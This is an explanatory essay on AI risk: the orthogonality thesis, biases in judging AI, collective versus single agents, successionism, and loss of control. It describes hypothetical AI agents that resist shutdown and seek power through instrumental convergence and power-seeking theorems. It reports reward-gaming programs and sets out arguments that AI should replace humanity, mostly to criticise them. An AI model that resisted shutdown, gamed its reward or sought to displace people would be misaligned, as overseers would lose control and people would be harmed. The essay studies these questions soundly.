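One attempt to repair the argument uses a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same, so it might notice that paperclips don't matter much.

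If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already find means to their goal better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this far beyond the game couldn't go a little further and realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Defenders of the argument allow the program the first kind of thought but not the second, and Müller and Cannon write that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

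The best answer is that understanding a moral reason is different from being moved by it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts that a superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, and implies only that such a system might not care about those answers. Similarly, con artists often understand very well what their victims think is fair, and use this knowledge to rob them.

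Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why reflection might not help. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. (The tile-sliding program in the previous section had no reason to rewrite its scoring rule for the same reason.)

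Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip the maximiser makes, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

This answer makes the line look less arbitrary. Müller and Cannon list several thoughts as unavailable to the Go program, including that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided. The program could know and use the fact that stabbing hurts, but it may lack the motive to avoid hurting people. Another thought on their list, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, might help the program win, so defenders have no reason to exclude it.

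Both premises can then use the same meaning of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The argument also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, even though the word "orthogonal" suggests a graph with intelligence along one axis. Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and says an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves on at least one without getting worse on any other, a relation known as dominance.

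Häggström concedes that the answer fails if a demanding kind of moral realism is true, in which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then abandon its goal. Häggström admits that assuming it has a stable goal partly assumes what he is defending. He doubts that all three conditions hold but thinks they might, so he concludes that this possibility reduces the risk without eliminating it.

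Dung is less willing to concede this. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. But strong internalists already have to explain people who talk expertly about ethics and aren't motivated to act on it. They usually reply that such people aren't making sincere moral judgements. They could say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung says is "not comforting".

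So the charge of equivocation doesn't refute the argument. But the answer establishes only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the argument is much more worrying if bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that bad goals are possible to the claim that they are likely without saying so. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If that is right, highly capable systems would usually acquire some moral sensitivity, although the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

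As evidence on the other side, Dung points to reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to increase almost any score, however pointless, and game-playing programs have learned to move endlessly in circles because this earned them points. But those programs had narrow abilities. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward. Increasing a score in training may also be different from having that score as a goal. (Whether a system with strange goals would seek power is a question for the section on control.)

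### Human performance as the yardstick

Someone who attributes no human motives to AI can still judge it by how well it does what people do, and by whether it does it in the same way. Researchers who study animals have long struggled with this habit. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one form of it "anthropofabulation", in which people define a mental ability by its human version and exaggerate how well humans perform.

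Buckner finds anthropofabulation in the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. He concludes that a child who supposedly learns what a new toy is from a single example may have had tens of thousands. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve separate images a second, so ten minutes with the toy gives the child 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, many from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming.

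This corrects an unfair comparison but may overcorrect, because a person learns less from 7,000 similar views of one toy than from 7,000 different toys. It also doesn't clearly close the gap in Go. AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 human games and then played over 100 million against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Counting board positions instead of games would raise both totals, so Lee would still have needed to replay each game in his head about 2,000 times to catch up.

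Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two other biases. They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means concluding from a system's failure that it lacks an ability, when something else may have caused the failure. In a human case, a student who knows the answers might fail an exam because of panic.

Their AI example is a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. If the new order began Q, F, L, X, B, H, then QFL would become QFB and FLX would become FLH. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence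 that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting places along an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time couldn't do reliably without a programming tool. People also have to count places, but they can look back at the list.

Researchers can test that explanation by giving the model the tool and seeing whether its answers improve. They need such a test because, with enough ingenuity, anyone can blame any failure on something other than the ability in question. Whatever the cause of a failure, someone relying on the model still gets a wrong answer.

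The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is denying that a system is really competent because it doesn't solve a problem as a human would. They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a similar real case, a small network that had learned to add as people do on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It turned the numbers into angles and combined the rotations. Few people would think of adding this way, but the method also worked for pairs of numbers that had not appeared in training, where a network that had only memorised answers would have failed.

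Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, call seeing human traits in machines an automatic response that even technical experts have, and identify five assumptions that it has brought into research on language models. One is that a model has to reason in ordinary language. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that instead goes over a problem repeatedly in its internal numbers, without writing anything down. Researchers gave it a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big". After a few passes the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more passes it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer.

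A person can easily have both anthropomorphism and these anthropocentric biases, even though they lead to opposite errors. An observer might credit a chatbot with feelings because it writes warmly, then deny that it can add because its method uses angles.

### One being or many?

The paperclip maximiser has an inhuman goal but a familiar form. It is a single agent with one lasting purpose that surveys the world and decides what to do next. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, thinks much work on AI safety takes this form for granted. He calls this "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal.

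Animals have one viewpoint and do one thing after another because they descend from creatures that had to keep a single body alive in order to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so Drexler argues that they could be like animals in these ways but don't have to be. He considers even the rational agent of economics and decision theory anthropomorphic, because theorists invented it as an idealised human. Yudkowsky and Bostrom warn against assuming that AI would have human motives, but those warnings don't address the assumption that it would be a single, unified agent.

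In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed an alternative in which advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could cover all the tasks people expect of a superintelligence, without any one of them having long-term goals of its own.

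Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans moved further from the idea of an artificial person in a 2025 article in *Science*. They described large AI models as cultural and social technologies that, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, help people use what other people know. On this view, comparing a model's intelligence with a person's is a bit like comparing a library's intelligence with a person's.

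The comparison works well for a chatbot that explains tax law. It seems to work less well for a system that proves a new theorem, though market prices also provide information that no individual had. A better objection is that neither a library nor a price can take on a job and carry it out.

Susan Schneider, who coined "savant systems", keeps the idea of a single mind but suggests that many AI systems and their users, linked through the internet, might form it together as a "global brain". An individual chatbot would then be only part of the intelligent thing, and perhaps a person would be too. Drexler's services could become something similar if they were connected enough, so a superintelligence might exist even if no single machine were superintelligent.

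*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the expectation that one giant mind will improve itself until it is godlike. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in constantly changing combinations, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

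They also see a society inside a single model. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working before they answer. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that this working often reads like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers deliberately made the working more conversational, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Rewarding models for correct answers made the debates more common, even though nobody had trained them to debate.

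This is good evidence that debate helps with reasoning, but weaker evidence that a model contains several minds. A person who argues with herself is still one person, and a single set of parameters produces every voice in the model's debate.

A group of identical agents may also lack some of the benefits of a society. Suppose three advisers each give the right answer 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Evans and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want developers to design groups with distinct roles and organised disagreement.

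Companies are an older kind of collective intelligence. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding discusses an example from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design microprocessors, and faster chips then improve the computers that help design the next ones. No person could do this work alone. Intel has been improving its own tools this way for decades, yet growth has been steady rather than explosive. This supports the view that collective intelligence can improve itself without runaway growth. But faster chips don't make Intel's engineers think faster. If AI did their work, the cycle might speed up a great deal.

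### Does competition favour integrated agents?

Defenders of the single agent can reply that separate services won't last. Each handoff between services loses time and information unless someone manages it. An agent that handles the whole job and acts without waiting for instructions should work faster and more cheaply, so customers will prefer it. Hendrycks's argument about competitive pressure to delegate decisions supports the same conclusion. Developers might start with services and later find more demand for agents.

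Competition among many agents does not imply that one will dominate the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on a blog in 2008 whether one would. Yudkowsky thought a single system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected many projects to trade improvements and advance together.

The effort of handing over work is a good reason to have one system manage a whole job, but a much weaker reason to have it manage every job or to give it a purpose that lasts after the job is done. A firm benefits if its accounting agent remembers last year's accounts, but it gains little if that agent shares a lasting goal with its translation agent.

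How people use agents in 2026 fits this distinction fairly well. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review published in August, describes autonomous systems, often made up of several agents, that pursue goals and divide complex tasks into smaller ones. According to Evans and colleagues, an agent with a difficult task can now start new copies of itself, give each one part of the work and combine the results. Customers can therefore hand over a whole job, as the reply predicts, but the agent that takes it on may be a temporary team rather than a single mind with a plan for the world.

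Drexler could fairly call such a team a service, since a person sets the task and the team's work ends when the task is done. The team works as an agent but is still a service to the person who pays for it. OpenClaw, an open-source platform, comes closer to the integrated agent, because people use it to build agents that stay on a computer and do many kinds of jobs.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is poor evidence of a society of agents, though Evans and colleagues present it as an early glimpse of one. *Autoreflection* (2026) recounts that technology news hailed Moltbook as the arrival of AGI, then within days reported that humans could operate accounts and pose as agents. *Autoreflection* also discusses a popular paper from a site for agents' research, in which an author called JiroWatanabe writes that "Agentic minds are rain, not river", because a pattern persists while each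 new instance starts without the memories of the last. JiroWatanabe could be one agent, an agent with several sub-agents, or a human pretending to be an agent.

The number of minds involved depends on what is counted as one, such as the model's parameters, each running copy, the team working on a job or the product that customers know by name. For practical purposes, the number of copies probably matters less than what they share. Copies that have separate memories and work for different customers have little chance to act together. If a company gave thousands of them one memory and one lasting goal, they could behave much like the single being that Drexler thinks people wrongly take for granted.

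## Would a more intelligent successor have a claim to replace us?

Successionism is the view that it would be good or right for AI to replace humanity. Its supporters usually predict that AI will surpass people and conclude that AI should have the future. The prediction alone can't support that conclusion, just as a burglar may be certain to get into a house without having any right to live there. Successionists therefore also need a moral premise, and many argue that greater minds matter more.

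### From a scale of ability to a scale of worth

Stephen Jay Gould complained that psychologists had turned intelligence into a number for ranking people by their "intrinsic and unalterable mental worth". A commentary in The New Atlantis argues that general intelligence has no logical connection to "mental worth". A doctor can accept that IQ scores predict success at school and still treat a broken leg without asking for the patient's score.

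People have often made the leap from superior intelligence to a right to rule. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces it back to Aristotle, who held that people who possess reason should rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified power by divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, colonial powers again used Aristotle's argument to justify conquest, claiming that the peoples whose land they took were mentally inferior and so unfit to govern themselves.

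Intelligence tests made such rankings look scientific. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement used its successors to rank whole populations. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the US Army's tests of 1.75 million recruits to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in much stricter immigration laws.

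This history counts against the step from "more intelligent" to "entitled to rule". For centuries people took that step confidently, relying on rankings that were often false and usually put themselves on top. Successionists rank their own species below its successor, but they still need an argument for the step. The history doesn't make the concept of intelligence useless. Cave says that it doesn't discredit all intelligence testing, and calls the idea of abandoning the word "quixotic".

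Cave also uses the history to explain why some people fear superintelligence. If affluent white men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, a more intelligent machine threatens them most. That may explain who worries loudest, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right about the danger.

### The argument and its supporters

In general form, the successionist argument runs like this:

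1. What matters most is intelligence, or rich and happy experience.
2. AI will have far more of it than humans.
3. The future should go to whoever has the most of what matters.
4. Therefore AI should inherit the future, even if humanity comes to an end.

The best-known supporters hold quite different versions of this view. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued in four steps that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He said that nobody governs the whole world and there is no consensus about how to run it, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

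All four steps are predictions, so even if they are correct, they don't give AI a moral claim to replace us. The last step is also weaker than it seems, because the most intelligent people don't usually run countries, even though humans dominate other animals.

Sutton bases his moral case on how people should feel. He told Patel that, from "the point of view of the universe", stars, planets and life have led to a fourth great stage, the age of designed things. He wants people to take pride in starting it and to avoid the "entitlement" of thinking they should always do well because they were here first. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends meeting AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In another talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

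But the universe has no point of view, so anyone who ranks its stages has to supply the values. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because people can't decline something that will happen anyway.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, puts more weight on merit. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he describes the subject of his "worthy successor" series as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer in succession, understands him to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

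Sutton appeared in the second episode of the series, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, but he disagrees with Faggella about what people should do. Faggella asks them to work out what would make a successor worthy and then create it, while Sutton thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants. If everyone took Sutton's view, nobody would check whether the successor was worthy.

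The most careful case for replacement is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which argues from well-being rather than intelligence. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, and to leave out human afflictions such as cruelty, ageing and desires that can't be satisfied. He also holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. Land, energy and materials are limited, and he argues that they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures. He concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be for humanity to die out and make room for them.

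### Does intelligence make a being matter more?

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status and a pocket calculator doesn't, although the calculator is much better at arithmetic. The obvious difference is that the baby is sentient, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad. A dentist who gave less anaesthetic to patients with low IQs would be doing something very wrong, because their pain is as bad as anyone's. The clever animals people know are also sentient, so intelligence seems to accompany what gives a being moral status rather than confer that status itself.

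A defender of the scale can answer that most people think a human's death is worse than a mouse's, and that the difference must have something to do with their minds. Humans make plans, love particular individuals and know that they will die, so they lose more by dying. A superintelligence with richer plans and attachments might then rank above people as people rank above mice.

One way to block this argument is to treat the relevant abilities as a threshold. Citizens can vote at 18 but don't get a second vote at 40, and perhaps any being that can reflect on its own life counts fully, however clever it is. That fits how people think they should treat one another. It's a weaker defense against superintelligence, because anyone who uses a threshold to put people above mice has to explain why a higher one couldn't put something above people. However, nobody has described what would lie beyond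 that higher threshold, so successionists can't yet claim that AI will cross it.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" because it hides the difference between performing tasks and being a person. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 why solving problems faster should make a machine superhuman if it can't reflect on itself, feel for others or understand right and wrong. Anyone who ranks such a system above people must already think of a person as a collection of tasks. OpenAI's definition of AGI encourages this mistake because it refers to economically valuable work, which doesn't include a daughter sitting with her dying father.

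People who call an AI "superhuman" can say that they are describing only its performance. A crane has superhuman strength, and nobody concludes that it is more than a person. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is also about performance. This is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't help successionists, because a crane's strength doesn't give it a claim to anything.

Vallor also says that AI tools are "dark inside", with no feelings or awareness. If this is false, or becomes false, much of the argument would have to change. Advances since 2024 don't settle the question, because better performance doesn't prove experience. Shiller argues that if engineers can copy what neurons do, they can build creatures that act as people do, and that we would then be under considerable pressure to think they feel as people do. This argument is stronger for a faithful copy of a brain than for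 a language model, which learned to write like people from what people have written.

The uncertainty is a strong reason against replacement in particular. If people let machines that felt nothing replace them, they would give up all human happiness and create none, which would be a catastrophe by Shiller's own standard.

### Would better lives justify replacement?

If AI systems do have experiences, and their lives are better than ours, Shiller's case depends on what people owe to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today. Yet those who would suffer from it couldn't say that the decision had made them worse off, because under a different policy different couples would have met and other people would have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with much less well-being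 when a better one was available. If so, Shiller argues, there's no good reason to deny that people should also choose a much better future when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if everyone in it is artificial.

Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "replacement" suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and allows that people may have a right to go on having children. Humanity would shrink as people had fewer children. If every generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or roughly 800 years. But humanity wouldn't die out if a few communities kept having large families, and Shiller does not say that anyone may stop them.

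So even the best argument for replacement is about what people have reason to do, and it doesn't give an AI a right to displace anyone. A family of six might get far more happiness from a house than the widower who lives in it, but that doesn't entitle them to evict him. Most people would say this is mainly because the house is his, though a strict utilitarian might say that evictions are wrong only because of the fear and disorder they cause.

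People now alive may also lose more than Shiller assumes. He pictures the last humans living in comfort, with one another and their artificial progeny for company. But many human projects, from cathedrals to cancer research, make sense partly because others will carry them on. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that artificial beings could do this and so add meaning to human lives. If he is right, the last generations would lose less through human extinction. However, his argument supports creating artificial offspring in addition to human children, not in place of them.

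Another difficulty, which *Eigenism* (2026) describes, is that adding up happiness can favour a vast number of barely happy digital minds. For example, 8 billion people with 100 units of happiness each have 800 billion units in total. A hundred trillion AI systems with a hundredth of a unit each have a trillion, which is more, although no single life is much good.

*Eigenism* answers that individuals carry more moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so interchangeable agents add little. This protects people from being replaced by many copies of the same mind, but it wouldn't protect them from being replaced by happy, varied artificial minds. Shiller expects that designers could make such minds far more varied than humans, who share similar bodies and goals. He adds that if human diversity still had some special value, a token number of people in small communities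 would be enough to preserve it.

Shiller accepts that readers may take his paper as a reductio, an argument whose conclusion is so unacceptable that one of its assumptions must be wrong. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that something better can make up for the loss of what people value now. Parents who could exchange their daughter for a happier child wouldn't be tempted, and it would be odd to call their refusal a miscalculation.

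### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice in favour of one's own species, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Shiller makes the same charge, comparing attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

The essay *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required a biological body. Its author opposes succession out of loyalty. The author would never agree to sterilise or kill family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and feels much the same about humanity. The author accepts gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. The essay contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise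 the chimps and take over the planet.

The essay calls this preference hardwired. One reader replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, which they work hard to suppress. This is a good objection. Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so a preference needs some defence beyond the fact that people were born with it.

A better defence of preferring human descendants rests on how the preference affects others. Parents may buy their own child a bicycle while other children go without, but they may not steal another child's bicycle. Racism is wrong largely because it harms people who exist and denies them what they are owed. Deciding not to build a successor harms nobody in this way, because the successor never exists. Shiller could reply that wrecking the climate is wrong even though it harms no particular future person either. That would give people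 a reason to improve the future, but it wouldn't show that wanting human grandchildren is bigoted.

The charge would be much stronger if sentient AI existed and people mistreated it for being a machine, as Sutton fears when he talks about slaves. Loyalty to humans couldn't excuse that. But people could treat AI fairly without handing over the planet, just as a country can treat immigrants well without its citizens leaving.

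Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity should be preserved because humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. This argument does not appeal to loyalty. They consider an artificial successor as a way to pass on that value if something else, such as an incurable virus, brings humanity to the brink of extinction. Presumably an AI with the same traits would have the same kind of value, which is a reason to make room for both.

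Sutton suggests that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. In their interview, Patel argued that kinship alone isn't very reassuring, because Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. He thought people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. When Sutton asked whether any values were universal, Patel doubted it, but said parents manage to teach honesty without settling what true morality is.

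### Does the label hide a wider movement?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, thinks the debate about successionism has been too easy on most of Silicon Valley. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres 2026) argues that the label covers only people who want to build new, independent minds that would displace humans. Many others reject that plan but want to become the successors themselves, by transforming their bodies or uploading their minds to computers. On Torres's view, biological humans would disappear either way, so reporters who write only about the first group mislead readers about who is on their side.

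Torres gives Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as examples of people outside the label. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain after death. Amodei has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he also sees risks in them. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when a columnist asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually said yes, then added that he wanted technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies.

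Torres recognises a "coexistence view", whose supporters want posthumans to live alongside ordinary people, and says Amodei would probably never publicly call for the species to die out. But Torres thinks coexistence couldn't last, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans, who would go on consuming resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes.

People who want both advanced AI and human survival think the two can coexist. A reader of *Why I am not a successionist* hoped for a world with plenty of humans, posthumans and sentient AIs of many kinds. Another proposed dividing the universe, giving everything within a billion light years to people with ordinary wishes and the rest to those with cosmic ambitions. If the reachable universe extends about ten billion light years, as a third reader estimated, the first group's share would be a thousandth of its volume but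 would still contain millions of galaxies. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of someone else's utopia.

Torres is right that merging and uploading deserve the same scrutiny as replacement, since people could lose what they value in all three cases. The prediction that humans would soon vanish once they were no longer useful is less certain, because people look after relatives who can't work and set aside land for wolves. Whether more powerful beings would be as generous depends on what they want. The wolf example is only mildly reassuring, because people had wiped wolves out across much of Europe and the United States before deciding to protect them. Still, someone who hopes merging or uploading will bring a longer life or a sharper mind may be wrong about where it leads without wanting humanity to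 end.

Handover, in which a benevolent AI takes charge of humanity's future, fits neither Torres's categories nor the successionist label. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that successionism doesn't seem common in San Francisco and that most people there want humanity to survive, though many of them would accept a handover. The research group Forethought argues for handover on the grounds that AI will make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. Plato made a similar case for rule by philosophers. Neither argument shows that better judgment is enough to justify ruling people without their consent, which even a surgeon who knows best needs from a patient.

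*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports that Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports handover. A supporter of handover can sincerely deny being a successionist, because humans would still live, perhaps very comfortably, but would no longer run the world.

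## What does the framing lead people to expect about control?

Many people first meet the idea of losing control of AI through a comparison with gorillas. In a 2015 interview with NPR, the US public radio network, Bostrom said that intelligence explains humans' power over other animals, and that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Humans control gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
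2. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
3. Therefore AI will control humans.

Bostrom himself concluded only that such machines "could be very powerful relative to us". Bolder versions of the claim are common on podcasts, and Mike Brock wrote his critique, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), out of exasperation with them.

### What the gorilla comparison leaves out

Brock complains that the comparison makes listeners feel helpless without identifying which of a machine's abilities would make them so. It also leaves out how the machine would turn those abilities into power over people who resist. Podcast guests go from calling a machine "better at a task" to calling it "generally smarter", then "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", although each step needs its own evidence.

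Intelligence only partly explains why humans have the upper hand over gorillas. An unarmed person, however intelligent, would lose a fight with one. Humans prevail because there are billions of them, with guns, chainsaws and knowledge from earlier generations. Intelligence helped to produce all this, but it took many thousands of years, and gorillas could do nothing to interfere. People, by contrast, build AI systems, own the buildings where the systems run and can refuse them access to a bank account. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control over other species either. Humans are far more intelligent than rats and mosquitoes but have failed to get rid of them.

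A defender can reply that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster should expect to lose, even without knowing which moves will do it. That's true when both players start with the same pieces, as they do in chess. If the grandmaster starts with only a king and one pawn, the beginner may well win. So the forecast depends on what each side starts with as well as on skill.

The fate of gorillas shows that mental advantages can eventually add up to almost complete power over another species, but not that every mental advantage will.

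In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Since intelligence has no unit, the number adds only emphasis. "In every field" matters much more, because a system that beat people at everything would beat them at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, which would be alarming even if its lead were small.

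Wang posted the warning after an Anthropic employee, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Proving such a theorem takes extraordinary mathematical ability, but it doesn't give anyone power over other people. Wang did not think people were bound to lose control. He called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and urged AI companies to change course.

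### Does the fear project human drives onto machines?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a dominant male onto the idea of intelligence. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2019. People want status and power because they are social animals, and ancestors who won both left more offspring. A machine has no such ancestors, so it could be brilliant without wanting to be in charge.

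This is a sound objection to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. But humans endangered gorillas because farmers and miners wanted the land and hunters wanted meat, not because they wished to dominate the animals. An AI could likewise harm people while pursuing something else.

Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, turns this possibility into a prediction. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed it in 2008 and 2012. It needs no evolved drives:

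1. An agent has some final goal. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the goal is to fetch coffee.
2. The agent can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. Staying on would also help with almost any other goal, and so would money, information and computing power.
3. An agent that is good at finding means to its goal will therefore tend to seek these things.
4. People might switch it off, change its goal or want the same resources, so it has a reason to stop them.

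Such an agent would not need to fear death. As Brock notes, a system can choose actions that lead to an outcome without caring about it as a person would.

### From "useful" to "worth a catastrophe"

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks the argument for catastrophe needs much more. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even fewer people would try to take over the world. The argument would have to show that AI agents would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it, not just that they would find power useful or pursue some of it.

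Thorstad places this claim within a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first three steps are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The last three are that some unsafe agents will seek power over people, that they will end up disempowering all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only 26%. Doubts about single steps therefore matter, although a 26% risk of catastrophe would still be unacceptably high.

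Much of the dispute is about how far an agent's goals are likely to go wrong. Developers have often rewarded the wrong thing by mistake. One program was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple. When he asked GPT-4o, a far more sophisticated model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and explained why.

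The refusal shows that language models understand instructions much better than the tomato program did. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power, because a system can answer a moral question correctly without being motivated to act on the answer.

### Can mathematics show that AI would seek power?

Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems in 2021 that seem to support the prediction without assuming any particular goal. In a simplified case, an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and later choose one of three other outcomes. If its preferences are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will avoid shutdown three times out of four. With 99 other outcomes, it will avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

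Thorstad answers by imagining that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still only three outcomes outside it, the same reasoning implies that the agent will end up in Dreamland nine times out of twelve. Counting outcomes seems far more likely to be a poor guide to what an agent will do than to give designers an easy way to make AI safe, since anyone can change the count by dividing outcomes more finely.

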